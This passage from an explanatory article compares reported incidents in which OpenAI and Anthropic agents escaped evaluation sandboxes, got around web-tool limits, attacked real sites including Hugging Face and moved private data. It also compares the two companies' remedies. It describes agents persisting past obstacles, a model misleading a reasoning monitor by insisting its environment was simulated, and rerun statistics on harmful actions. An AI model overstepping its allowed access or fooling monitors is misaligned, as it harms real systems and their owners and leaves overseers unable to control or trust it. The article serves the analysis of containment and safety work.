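- It got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the effects as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the cases described in detail arose in everyday tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. Most followed a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which an agent that could not finish the task as given worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

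The failed assumption here was that an agent with a legitimate reason to use the web would use it only in legitimate ways. An allowlist can't easily enforce that, because the same website may have both pages to read and forms to submit. If the shop let its agent check the delivery company's website for delays, the agent might also file a compensation claim there in a customer's name. The shop could block form submissions, or give the agent a separate claims tool that requires approval.

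Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that security and monitoring measures are in place (see also Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This restriction removes the danger to real websites during those tests but makes the tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on the live web than it does with saved pages. It also doesn't help customers whose agents need the web.

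Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the October cases, and Anthropic thinks its evaluation tasks should have stated their targets, permitted actions and network limits. But people give agents vague tasks every day, and for those the company relies on several layers of protection, including training and classifiers.

### How the two companies' remedies differ

OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their sandboxes, restricted the internet and extended their monitoring. The details reflect what went wrong at each company:

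| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | High-risk work gets no direct or indirect access, only a service that supplies cached web content where a task needs it | Cybersecurity tests are offline by default, and since October no internal evaluation has had live access |
| Isolation | High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network limits | High-risk cybersecurity sandboxes have moved to stronger isolation |
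| Testing the boundary | OpenAI's models attack its research systems regularly | Testers check the settings before each evaluation, and the model tries to escape beforehand |
| Monitoring | Software reads the reasoning of the most capable models in all training and evaluations that use tools | A classifier blocks suspicious calls before they run, and other monitors review transcripts |
| Impossible tasks | Training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Testers confirm that each task has a solution |

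OpenAI's agents got through a network restriction, so the company focused on keeping one failed component from exposing the whole system. It removed the package service from the research environment and is preventing sandboxes from changing their own network limits. Anthropic's models faced no barrier, so the company mainly worked to confirm that barriers are in place. It also set rules for outside testers, because all four of its incidents happened in one partner's evaluations.

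OpenAI's approach protects better against an agent that can discover new flaws. Anthropic's checks are cheaper and address a more common mistake, a wrong setting. For a business such as the shop, that is probably a bigger risk than a flaw nobody has discovered, so it should start with the checks.

The companies also differ in speed. Anthropic's classifier acts automatically, while OpenAI gives its responders 30 minutes. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review, whereas OpenAI had let its evaluation continue after the June alert. This second comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic already knew about the breach of Hugging Face and had missed its own incidents for months.

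**Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning.** Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three July incidents. The monitor that reviews reasoning after a run caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Its Claude Code classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents, and the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

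This also matters for OpenAI, which is relying more heavily on monitoring models' reasoning. If a model misunderstands its situation, its written reasoning can mislead the monitor too. A firewall log would have recorded a connection to the real internet regardless of what the model had written about it.

### Engineering faults or bad conduct?

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their conduct matches what people intend). Claude had been told to attack a target and had been falsely told that everything around it was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the incidents to the misconfigured environment rather than to a model that decided to break out.

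Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the evaluations had been offline as intended. OpenAI's agents had tasks that may have been impossible, and some of their training had rewarded them for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Better engineering could have removed each of these conditions.

But Anthropic changed its assessment in September after studying the transcripts more closely. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also regrets drawing strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

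The best evidence for the new reading comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each tool call on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the harmful software. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. It abandoned the original plan only when the text stated outright that it was on the public internet, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

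Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 treated its target as real but as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model looked better in July because it had stopped by itself, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

OpenAI's incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but that more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined it. The set-up made the attack possible and tempting, but some agents refused and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, so it did not determine what every agent did.

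OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, because these evaluations are meant to measure everything a model can do. Anthropic's models still had their safety training. The incidents therefore exaggerate the danger from the same models in everyday products, where Anthropic thinks such severe behaviour is unlikely. They are still a fair test of containment, because a company that removes other safeguards for a test relies on the sandbox to contain the model.

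Engineering was more to blame in some cases than in others. An offline network would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. OpenAI did restrict the network, so its agents' willingness to exploit flaws mattered more. In the October cases, the agents were supposed to have web access, so the main causes were unclear tasks and the models' own conduct.

Newer models do seem to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on real systems.

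Instructions can help, but their effect fades quickly. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. A statement of scope at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little influence by the end, whereas a network block applies throughout.
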